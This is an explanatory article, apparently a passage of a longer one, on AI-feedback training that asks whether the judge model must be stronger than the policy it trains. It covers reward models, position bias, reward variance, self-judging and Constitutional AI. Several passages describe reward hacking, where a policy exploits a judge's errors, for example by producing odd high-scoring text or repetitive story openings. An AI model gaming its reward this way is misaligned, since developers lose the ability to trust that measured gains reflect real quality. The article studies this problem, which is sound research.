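# Does AI-feedback training need a stronger feedback model, and what happens when that model lacks domain expertise?

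## How AI feedback trains a model, and where the choice of judge enters

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), or AI-feedback training, a language model is trained on another model's judgments of its answers. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to write more like the ones people picked. The AI company Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much. They found little loss from the switch. Human raters preferred the new model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% after training on human feedback. AI feedback is now ordinary practice, and Lambert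 (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose latest version dates from November 2026, recommends trying it first, though larger operations will probably bring back human labels at some point.

In AI-feedback training, the model being trained is called the policy, and it learns from the preferences, scores or verdicts of a judge, or feedback model. Developers have to choose the judge before training starts. It can be a far larger model than the policy, a small model built for judging, or the policy itself. It is not obvious which works best, or whether any of them is good enough when the answers concern medicine or law.

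### From a pair of answers to a trained policy

Training starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Given a prompt, such as a request to summarise a Reddit post, it generates two answers. The judge receives the post and both summaries and outputs a preference for one. Repeating this tens of thousands of times produces a dataset of labelled pairs.

The labels then go into a reward model, a network that gives any single answer a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

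P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the labels in the dataset come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where y_w is the winning answer, y_l the losing one, and E the average over all pairs. Suppose the reward model scores a winner at 0.2 and the loser at 0.7. It has the pair the wrong way round, and the loss is about 0.97. If an adjustment lifts the winner to 1.2, the loss falls to about 0.47. Only the gap counts here. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in their statistical survey of the field, adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own.

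Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy generates answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drive the policy towards odd text that happens to score well (judge exploitation, or reward hacking), so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

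maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have drifted from the original ones. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. If the policy now produces some answer four times as often as the starting model did, and β is 0.1, the penalty takes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, off that answer's reward. Lee and colleagues set β at 0.05, in a version that also multiplies the reward by 1 − β. The penalty depends only on how far the policy drifts, so it is the same whether the policy moves towards a real improvement or towards a mistake of the judge's.

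Two variants are common. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, widening the gap between the winner's probability and the loser's, each relative to the starting model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and rewards each according to how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives DPO from the same penalised objective and says its main drawback is that it can learn only from preferences, not from other kinds of reward. In AI-feedback training, both variants still need a judge, either to label DPO's pairs or to score GRPO's answers, though a reward model fitted to the judge can do the scoring instead.

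Information about quality enters through the judge, and the later steps mostly process what it supplied. Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to a judge's labels is a way of copying the judge into a smaller network. The reward model also becomes outdated during training, because it learned from the starting model's answers and the policy's answers look less and less like those as the policy changes. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels as "low-noise and high-bias". Human raters' judgments vary, while a single judge repeats the same leanings through the whole dataset.

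### Reading a preference or a score off the judge

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities can be used to measure a preference. Lee and colleagues gave the judge a prompt containing instructions, the text, and two candidate summaries numbered 1 and 2, ending with the words "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, which records how strongly the judge favored one summary as well as which one it favored. With their basic prompt, having the judge write out its reasons first raised its agreement with human raters on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%.

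The order of the answers affects which one the judge prefers, an effect called position bias. When the same researchers showed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family picked the answer in the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. To address this, they averaged the two results.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference that can make. When answer A comes first, the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.64 and "2" a probability of 0.16, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A 0.80. When B comes first, the rescaled probability of "1" is 0.55, which now counts for B and leaves A with 0.45. Averaging the two results gives A 0.625 and B 0.375. A reward model fits that soft label best when it scores A about 0.51 above B. From the first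 result alone, it would have learned a gap of 1.39, nearly three times as large.

Judges newer than PaLM 2 still show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four of them choose between closely matched summaries of news articles. Reversing the order flipped between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The favoured slot was nearly always the one next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom reversed the lean for most of the judges. Letting the judge answer "equal", and making it reflect on one criterion at a time, cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is worst when the two answers differ little in quality,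 which matters for training because both answers often come from the same policy. Averaging over both orders cancels a steady lean towards one slot, but a judge that gives the first slot 0.8 whatever it contains ends up with a label of exactly 50:50, which carries no information about which answer is better.

Developers can also do without pairs and ask the judge to rate one answer from 1 to 10. In the direct-scoring method of Lee and colleagues, the score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each number:

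s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10,

which they then rescale to run from −1 to 1. Say the judge puts 0.2 on a rating of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. Then s = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1, and on the new scale that is (7.1 − 5.5) / 4.5, or about 0.36. A second answer with 0.05 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.45 on 8 gets 7.4, or about 0.42. Had the developers read off only the most probable rating, both answers would have scored 7 and the policy would have had nothing to learn from the comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why a judge's ratings and its pairwise choices contradict each other.

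Using the judge's probabilities matters less than it used to. According to Lambert, developers now more commonly have the judge explain its reasoning and then select an answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that after a judge writes out its reasoning, it tends to put nearly all the probability on one rating, so the average rating is about the same as the most probable one. Leaving out the reasoning spread the probabilities again and often made the judge more accurate, especially when the average was used as the score.

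The two routes also differ in how much computing a large judge requires. With a reward model, the judge labels the pairs once, before reinforcement learning begins, so even a very large judge may be practical. Direct scoring avoids the problem of the reward model going out of date, but it calls the judge on every answer the policy generates, so Lee and colleagues used their smallest PaLM 2 model to save computing.

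### What "stronger" can mean

Someone who says that the judge should be stronger than the policy could mean several things, and they come apart in practice.

The simplest difference between judges is size. In the PaLM 2 experiments, label agreement (the share of answer pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer as a human rater) rose from 62.7% for the smallest model to 73.8% and 78.0% for the two larger ones. Human raters of such summaries agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time, so the largest judge did about as well as another person would have. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a similar but less steady improvement when testing six Qwen2.5 models on 1,600 news summaries. The correlation between the judge's ratings and those of three experts rose from 0.13 at half a billion parameters to 0.55 at 32 billion, but the 3-billion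 model did worse than the 1.5-billion one, which Narayanan attributes to prompt sensitivity. A larger model can also be more biased by the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half, and found a gap of 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.013 for the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini.

A second meaning is agreement with human labels, which depends on whose labels are used. The 32-billion-parameter judge that correlated at 0.55 with the experts correlated at 0.04 with five crowdworkers who had rated the same summaries. The crowdworkers don't seem to have been careless, since they agreed with each other quite well (about 0.62), but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's did. The two panels worked under somewhat different procedures, so expertise may not be the whole explanation.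 Still, saying that a judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete without saying which humans. Raw agreement also overstates how well a judge matches human raters, because two raters will often agree by chance. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a popular test of human preferences between chatbot answers, corresponds to only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

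Judges also differ in their ability to solve the task. A judge may share people's taste in answers but be unable to tell a correct proof from a wrong one. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 ranked seventeenth and fifth. The MT-Bench scores are close together, so some of these differences in rank mean little. But Llama was clearly weak on JudgeBench, where its chance-corrected agreement was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

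A judge's knowledge of the field is separate from its general ability. A model can be excellent at mathematics and not know what a dietitian would check before recommending a high-potassium diet to someone with kidney disease. Lee and colleagues, whose tasks needed no such knowledge, wrote that in medicine, law and employment the gold standard should be human experts trained to assign preferences.

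A judge's strength can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the policy, the model being trained. A small judge may grade poorly even when the policy is smaller still, while a leading model may grade its own answers very well. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the judge was the largest PaLM 2 model and the policy was the smallest, so the success of those runs cannot show whether training needs a judge that is strong in absolute terms or one that is stronger than the policy.

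A judge can therefore be strong in one sense and weak in another, and people who disagree about judges often mean different things by "strong". Some want a judge stronger than the policy. Others let the policy judge itself, train a small judge on the task, or have the policy imitate a strong model's answers instead of learning from a judge's verdicts. They disagree on four questions: which of a judge's errors training passes on to the policy, how far the policy learns to exploit those errors, how much general-purpose judges disagree with domain experts, and what can supply the knowledge those judges lack.

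## The case for a judge stronger than the model it trains

A policy learns what counts as a good answer from its judge's labels, so whenever the judge picks the worse of two answers, training nudges the policy in the wrong direction. The case for a judge stronger than the policy is that it makes this mistake less often. Even a very large judge is affordable when it labels the pairs only once, to train a reward model. The argument holds even if weaker judges are useful, as long as the stronger judge's extra accuracy is worth the extra cost.

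### Better labels, made once

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2, in which larger judges agreed with human raters more often and were less affected by the order of the answers. When the smallest judge picked the same position after the answers were swapped, it picked the second position 99% of the time. The largest judge leaned towards the first position, but less strongly. A reward model trained on the largest judge's labels matched 74.2% of held-out human preferences, compared with 66.4% for one trained on the smallest judge's labels.

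Lee and colleagues ran only a small test of whether better labels lead to a better policy. They trained two policies on labels from the same judge, prompted in two ways. The judge agreed with human raters 76.1% of the time when given a short instruction, and 78.0% when given a detailed one that also asked for reasoning. Raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. That is a large gain from a two-point difference in agreement, and with only two policies it could partly be luck. The test also varied the prompt, not the judge. When the researchers replaced the largest judge with one the size of the policy, the win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 68%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

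The case on cost is easier to make. Lee and colleagues priced a label at GPT-4's 2023 rates. Each label took two calls, one for each order of the summaries, and each call read about 830 tokens at $0.03 per thousand and wrote 61 at $0.06 per thousand:

2 × (0.0249 + 0.0037) ≈ $0.06.

A commercial annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a 304-word comparison. Labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $62,000 with human annotators and a little over $5,000 with the model. A judge ten times as expensive would still cost less than the human annotators. The estimate excludes the work of setting up the labelling, and it uses rates for ordinary annotators, not physicians or lawyers.

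### What a larger judge does for the policy

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) reported that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training. The most systematic test since then points to larger gains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of both judge and policy on a creative-writing task, using Qwen3 models. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes, until it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This model was their gold measure for testing the policies, and it also labelled the story pairs used to train the smaller judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used these judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge chooses between them.

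The results are Elo ratings calculated from the gold measure's choices between stories. The judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached 1467 when trained with a judge of its own size, 1513 with an 8-billion judge, and 1630 with a 14-billion judge. On the standard Elo scale, the 163-point gap means that the policy trained with the largest judge would win about 72% of comparisons against the one trained with the smallest. The gains therefore continued with judges larger than the policy, as the view predicts.

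Policy size mattered more than judge size, though. A line fitted through all the matched runs gives a gain of 136 points for each doubling of the judge and 176 for each doubling of the policy. The best policy, at 1645 points, had 8 billion parameters and a judge half its size, and no matched run paired a policy that large with a bigger judge. A larger judge may still be worthwhile, because it needs extra compute only during training, whereas a larger policy needs it at every use. A 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge came within 15 points of the top score.

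It is less clear how much these ratings mean. The gold measure belongs to the same model family as the judges and supplied their training labels, so a larger judge may simply imitate it better. In one run, with judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the rating peaked when 94% of the stories began with the same line, a repetition that readers would presumably have noticed.

Mathematics gives a firmer standard because the answers are known. In *RLLM*, work that also appears in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on hard problems with several judges, none of which were given the correct answers. They then tested the policy on five sets of competition problems.

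| Judge | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 38.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 41.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained to judge this policy's answers | 43.4 |

Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters helped, but a further increase to 120 billion did not. Training the 32-billion judge on answers sampled from this particular policy, which a stronger model had marked right or wrong, did help further. It raised the judge's accuracy on such answers from 70% to 81%. The same training left the 1.7-billion judge at 57%, and the policy it then trained averaged 37.8, slightly worse than before. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a gap in ability between judge and policy is essential. They have a good case when the judge is trained this way, but the claim is too strong for policy training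 in general, because the policy gained 3.6 of the possible 8.2 points from a judge no larger than itself. Results on physics problems also complicate their conclusion, because the untrained 1.7-billion judge produced a better policy (17.8) than either of the large untrained judges (about 16.4). Only the trained 32-billion judge did better, at 18.8.

### Reasoning as a source of strength

A judge can also become stronger by thinking for longer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, with and without written reasoning before the verdict, on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy from 60% to 79% on difficult chat questions and from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks. The average gain over the whole test was about ten points, with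 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt gained less than half as much and took eight times the computation. Reasoning also made the judge more consistent. When the two answers were swapped, its verdict stayed the same in 91% of cases, up from 83%.

Reasoning can partly make up for a judge's smaller size. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did as well on difficult chat as the 4-billion judge without it, and better on reasoning tasks. But the 0.6-billion judge scored below 50% on difficult chat and on safety, which is worse than chance, with or without reasoning. On safety, a written list of criteria helped the larger models more than reasoning did (95% against 88% for the 4-billion model).

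A judge model seems to need a certain level of ability before reasoning helps it, and reasoning seems to help more as that ability increases. *RM-R1* (2025) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reason about their judgments and found that the gains increased roughly linearly with model size. This pattern is less reliable in reward models that only output a number. In two families that *RM-R1* cites, the versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters outscored those with 20 and 27 billion.

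According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), spending more computation on each judgment can work better than using a larger judge, but this depends on the judge. When Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write sixteen rationales for each pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human raters fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

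All these figures measure accuracy on fixed test pairs, and a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size than judges that answered immediately, yet the policy peaked higher under the immediate judge in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when its own training was stopped at 79.2% accuracy than when it ran for 50 more steps and reached 82.3%. *Think-RM*, by contrast, reports better policies from judges that reason at length.

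The reasoning may not have caused the worse results. Raychev and colleagues trained their two kinds of judge by different methods, and their gold measure is a model that answers without reasoning, so it may favor the same outputs as the judges that came out ahead. A different, much larger judge preferred the answer-at-once side in 42 of 80 pairs of stories, which is close to even.

### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

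The main objection to choosing a judge by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem for reinforcement learning with a reward model. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the policy's usual answers nearly the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

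Suppose a policy gives four different answers to a prompt, each a quarter of the time, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Scores from P | Scores from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

P ranks all six pairs correctly. Q ranks five correctly and reverses B and C. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step pushes an answer's probability up or down in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. P's average is 0.505, so answer A gets a push of 0.015. Q's average is 0.45, and A gets a push of 0.45, thirty times as much. Q also wrongly pushes B down and C up. Multiplying each answer's true quality by its push and adding the results gives a net effect of 0.05 for P and 1.10 for Q, so at the start of training the policy improves 22 times as fast under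 Q, the less accurate model.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance,

Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )² ],

where r̄(x) is the average score for prompt x, and E averages over the answers the policy actually gives. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3). In the example the variance is 0.000125 for P and 0.0875 for Q, a ratio of 700, so P's minimum training time is about nine times as long. The same bound holds for the true quality and not only for the reward model's own scores.

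Multiplying P's scores by 30 would not necessarily solve the problem. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, but this doesn't help if a model uses most of its scale on answers the policy hardly ever gives. A professor who grades on a scale meant for published papers may correctly find all of a beginner's essays about equally poor, but the beginner will learn little from the grades. The objection therefore matters especially for strong judges. The spread depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, and Razin and colleagues also prove that the reward model that works best for one policy can be very slow for another.

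The theory was tested on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model to stand in for the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them all similar scores. Training with it improved the policy much more slowly than training with five others that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training with some of the inaccurate models worked better than training on the true reward.

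This result weakens the case for a strong judge less than it might seem. Razin and colleagues deliberately built a perfectly accurate model whose scores were squeezed close together, so the experiment shows that such a judge is possible, not that large judges tend to be like that. The inaccurate models also only improved the policy faster at first. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell, because a policy that keeps optimizing an inaccurate score eventually exploits its errors.

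The training method matters too. GRPO rescales rewards by their standard deviation, which would remove most of the difference between P and Q but magnify any noise in P's tiny gaps by the same factor. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also apply to GRPO. For best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

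This suggests testing a judge on answers from the policy it will train. The results of Whitehouse and colleagues fit that advice. Besides the 32-billion-parameter judge trained on their policy's own answers, they trained two on answers from other models, and those two became more accurate on their own test sets without producing a better policy. Even in Lee and colleagues' test of two prompts, the reward model behind the winning policy was the less accurate one, at 74.2% against 77.9%.

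### What a strong judge costs

The argument that labels are made only once fails when the judge scores answers during training, as most of the judges in this section did. Whitehouse and colleagues used 32 prompts per step, eight answers to each, and up to 1,000 steps. Scoring the answers one at a time takes up to 256,000 calls to the judge. Comparing every answer with every other, in both orders, takes 56 calls per prompt instead of 8, or up to 1.8 million in all. Comparing one randomly chosen answer with the other seven, in both orders, takes 14 per prompt. A developer who repeats the run with a different setting has to make all the calls again, whereas stored labels can be reused.

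Money spent on the judge could instead go to a larger policy or to more answers per prompt. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed budget that includes the judge's computation. That is a fairer test than most comparisons of judges, which don't count the larger judge's extra computation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training tolerates wrong verdicts well enough that a cheap judge is sufficient. Its most trusted judges graded only the finished policies, because using them during training would have cost too much.

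At least one large developer uses judges larger than the models they train. According to *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), a copy of the model card published by the hosting company FriendliAI, NVIDIA trained the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super with a 235-billion-parameter judge. FriendliAI also lists a judge of that size for the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, nearly eight times the size of the policy. Both judges read a conversation and two candidate answers, then output a helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking score. NVIDIA's choice shows that it thought large judges were worth the expense, but not how a smaller judge would have performed.

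Developers who cannot run a stronger judge themselves have to rent one and depend on its owner. Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not be exactly reproducible, because Google can change the PaLM 2 models it offers through its cloud service. A change partway through a project would be worse, because the policy would start learning from a different judge.

Companies that sell access to leading models have often forbidden customers to use the outputs, which include preference labels, to develop competing models. Whether a training run breaks such a rule depends on the provider's wording, so developers need to check it before they collect the labels. Using a judge with open weights avoids most of these restrictions. The judge for Nemotron 3 Super, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and doesn't limit what people do with the outputs. But at one byte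 per parameter, its weights alone take up 235 gigabytes, which is more than fits on any one of the H200 chips that Whitehouse and colleagues used.

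## The case for letting a model judge itself

A developer who has just trained the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to judge its answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation, in which human labels are also expensive and carry little information in areas where the model already outperforms people. The remaining option is self-judging, in which the policy, or the checkpoint it started from, judges the policy's answers.

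This argument applies only to the few developers at the frontier, since the rest could in principle use someone else's better model. Even at the frontier, the same weights may be a stronger judge than the policy when they have time to reason or when the prompt contains information the policy never saw. Self-judging also works only if a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, whether or not a stronger judge is available.

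### Recognising an answer and producing one

Judging an answer can be easier for a language model than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured it at OpenAI by having a model write two answers and keep the one it considered less likely to be flawed. The kept answers were better on average than single answers, both for summaries and for artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. However, their models had learned to spot flaws from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that a model without that training would do as well.

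Song and colleagues turned the idea into a definition that fits training directly. Let J(π) be the average quality of the policy's answers, and let π_g be the distribution of answers that remains after judge g has filtered or reweighted them. Then

gap(π, g) = J(π_g) − J(π).

In self-judging, g is the policy itself. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 correct and 20 wrong, so 73% of the kept answers are correct and the gap is 13 points. Training on them can raise the policy's accuracy towards 73%. If the judge accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however accurate the policy was.

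A model that already gets 99% right can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement. In the example, this relative gap is 13 out of 40, or about 0.32. They measured both quantities on two sets of mathematics problems, sampling 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. When the models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation. This is encouraging for frontier developers, whose models have had the most pretraining.

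The absolute gains were small. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, three prompts for a verdict gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. The prompts caught partly different mistakes, so a developer without a stronger judge can get more out of the one they have by combining prompts.

The same study also supports the case for a stronger judge. The gap grew when Song and colleagues made the judge larger and kept the policy fixed. It shrank when they made only the policy larger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to see. Self-judging can therefore work and still miss a good deal of the improvement that a stronger judge could provide.

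### Where judging is no easier

Self-judging fails most clearly on trivia. Song and colleagues gave Qwen2 models 3,610 factual questions. The largest model answered 41% correctly, and no model gained as much as one point from judging its own answers. They argue that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so checking the answer adds almost nothing.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training on the same facts. After further training on unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. For facts, then, the gap exists when a model has seen a fact a few times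 but not often enough to recall it, or has partly forgotten it.

Large commercial models show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If those two checks are independent, it accepts the right score and rejects the wrong one in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of disputes between the two, and does the reverse in about 2%.

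These tests are easier than self-judging in one respect. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas a model judging itself has to reject wrong answers that were plausible enough for it to write. That may be why Song and colleagues saw no gain on trivia. Davidson and colleagues also found that models retrained on a new answer to an old question gave the new answer but still accepted both as correct. In fields where knowledge changes, such as medicine, such a judge would presumably reward outdated advice as readily as current advice.

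Small models often cannot judge themselves even where checking is easy in principle. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing from filtering their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of the puzzles, but filtering raised that by 17 points. In mathematics, Song and colleagues found no such gain for their weakest models with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. Some questions are also as hard to judge as to answer. Checking a plan to solve climate change, an example from Saunders and colleagues, may raise economic questions that depend on predictions about the climate.

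The gap can also shrink as a model trains on its own judgments. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on answers the models had approved themselves, with the updated model judging each new round. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for 7 billion parameters as for 72 billion. The models' answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a problem, the models were less likely than before to get it right at least once, perhaps because they had rejected correct answers that were rare. In the two smaller models, part of the first round's gain came from learning to put the answer in the format the test required rather than from better reasoning, which is a reason to be careful with any reported gain from self-training.

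### What Constitutional AI used as its judge

*Constitutional AI* is often cited as the original example of a model supervising itself. Anthropic started with a model that people had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model wrote an answer, criticised it according to a written principle, and revised it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and used it as the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

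The policy then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model read both, along with one of 16 principles chosen at random, and picked the less harmful answer. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train the reward model.

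The feedback model was separate from the policy being trained, so this was not strictly self-judging. The basic version used a pretrained language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and the version with written reasoning used the helpful model from the first stage. Still, the feedback model was no stronger than the policy, at least in size, since both had 52 billion parameters in the main experiments.

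Letting a model judge itself worked well by the standards of the time. Crowdworkers found models trained this way less harmful than models trained on human labels for harmlessness. On 438 test comparisons written by the researchers, a 52-billion-parameter model that reasoned before choosing did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

The researchers do not seem to have fully trusted the feedback model's confidence. After writing out its reasoning, the model gave nearly all the probability to one answer. Policies trained with these probabilities as labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%. A label of 99% for answer A became 60%, so the policy learned which answer the feedback model preferred but very little about how strongly.

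People still set much of the standard by writing the principles and example judgments in the prompt and providing all the labels for helpfulness. The judge also needs no specialist knowledge to tell which of two replies to someone trying to steal wifi is less harmful, so its success there is weak evidence that it could compare two treatment plans.

### The same model as judge and policy

Lee and colleagues more directly tested judges no larger than the policy. Their policies were always PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model, and human raters compared each trained policy with its starting point.

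| Task | Judge | How the judge's opinion reached the policy | Raters preferred the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Largest PaLM 2 | Through a reward model | 71% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS | Through a reward model | 68% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS | Direct scores from 1 to 10 | 74% |
| Helpful dialogue | Largest PaLM 2 | Through a reward model | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 XS, same checkpoint as the policy | Direct scores from 1 to 10 | 66% |

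The drop from 71% to 68% was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the judges are equal. If they trained equally good policies, a difference at least this large would occur only about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The drop was surprisingly small, given that the small judge agreed with human raters far less often. One possible reason is that random mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of labels.

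Only the last row shows strict self-judging. In the summary experiments, the judge was a version of XS trained to follow instructions in general, while the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The two were the same size but trained differently, so the judge might have had information the policy lacked. For helpful dialogue, the policy started from the same instruction-following checkpoint that gave the scores, and it improved without information from any other model during reinforcement learning.

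Direct scoring did better than the reward model when both used the small judge. In side-by-side comparisons, raters preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helps because it avoids training a reward model to copy the judge, and because the judge doesn't go out of date as the policy changes.

The 74% and 66% runs differed in both judge and method, so the table does not show that a small judge beats a large one. Lee and colleagues did not run direct scoring with the largest model, which might have done better still. The comparison is still useful for a developer on a fixed budget, because a small self-judge needs little enough compute to be called at every step.

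### Judging over several rounds

A judge frozen at the start of training cannot improve along with the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues saw this as a weakness of ordinary reward models, and also worried that human preferences would limit a model meant to become better than people. In their method, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The trained model then writes and scores the next set. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B was better at both following instructions and judging answers. It outscored Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where another language model chooses between answers.

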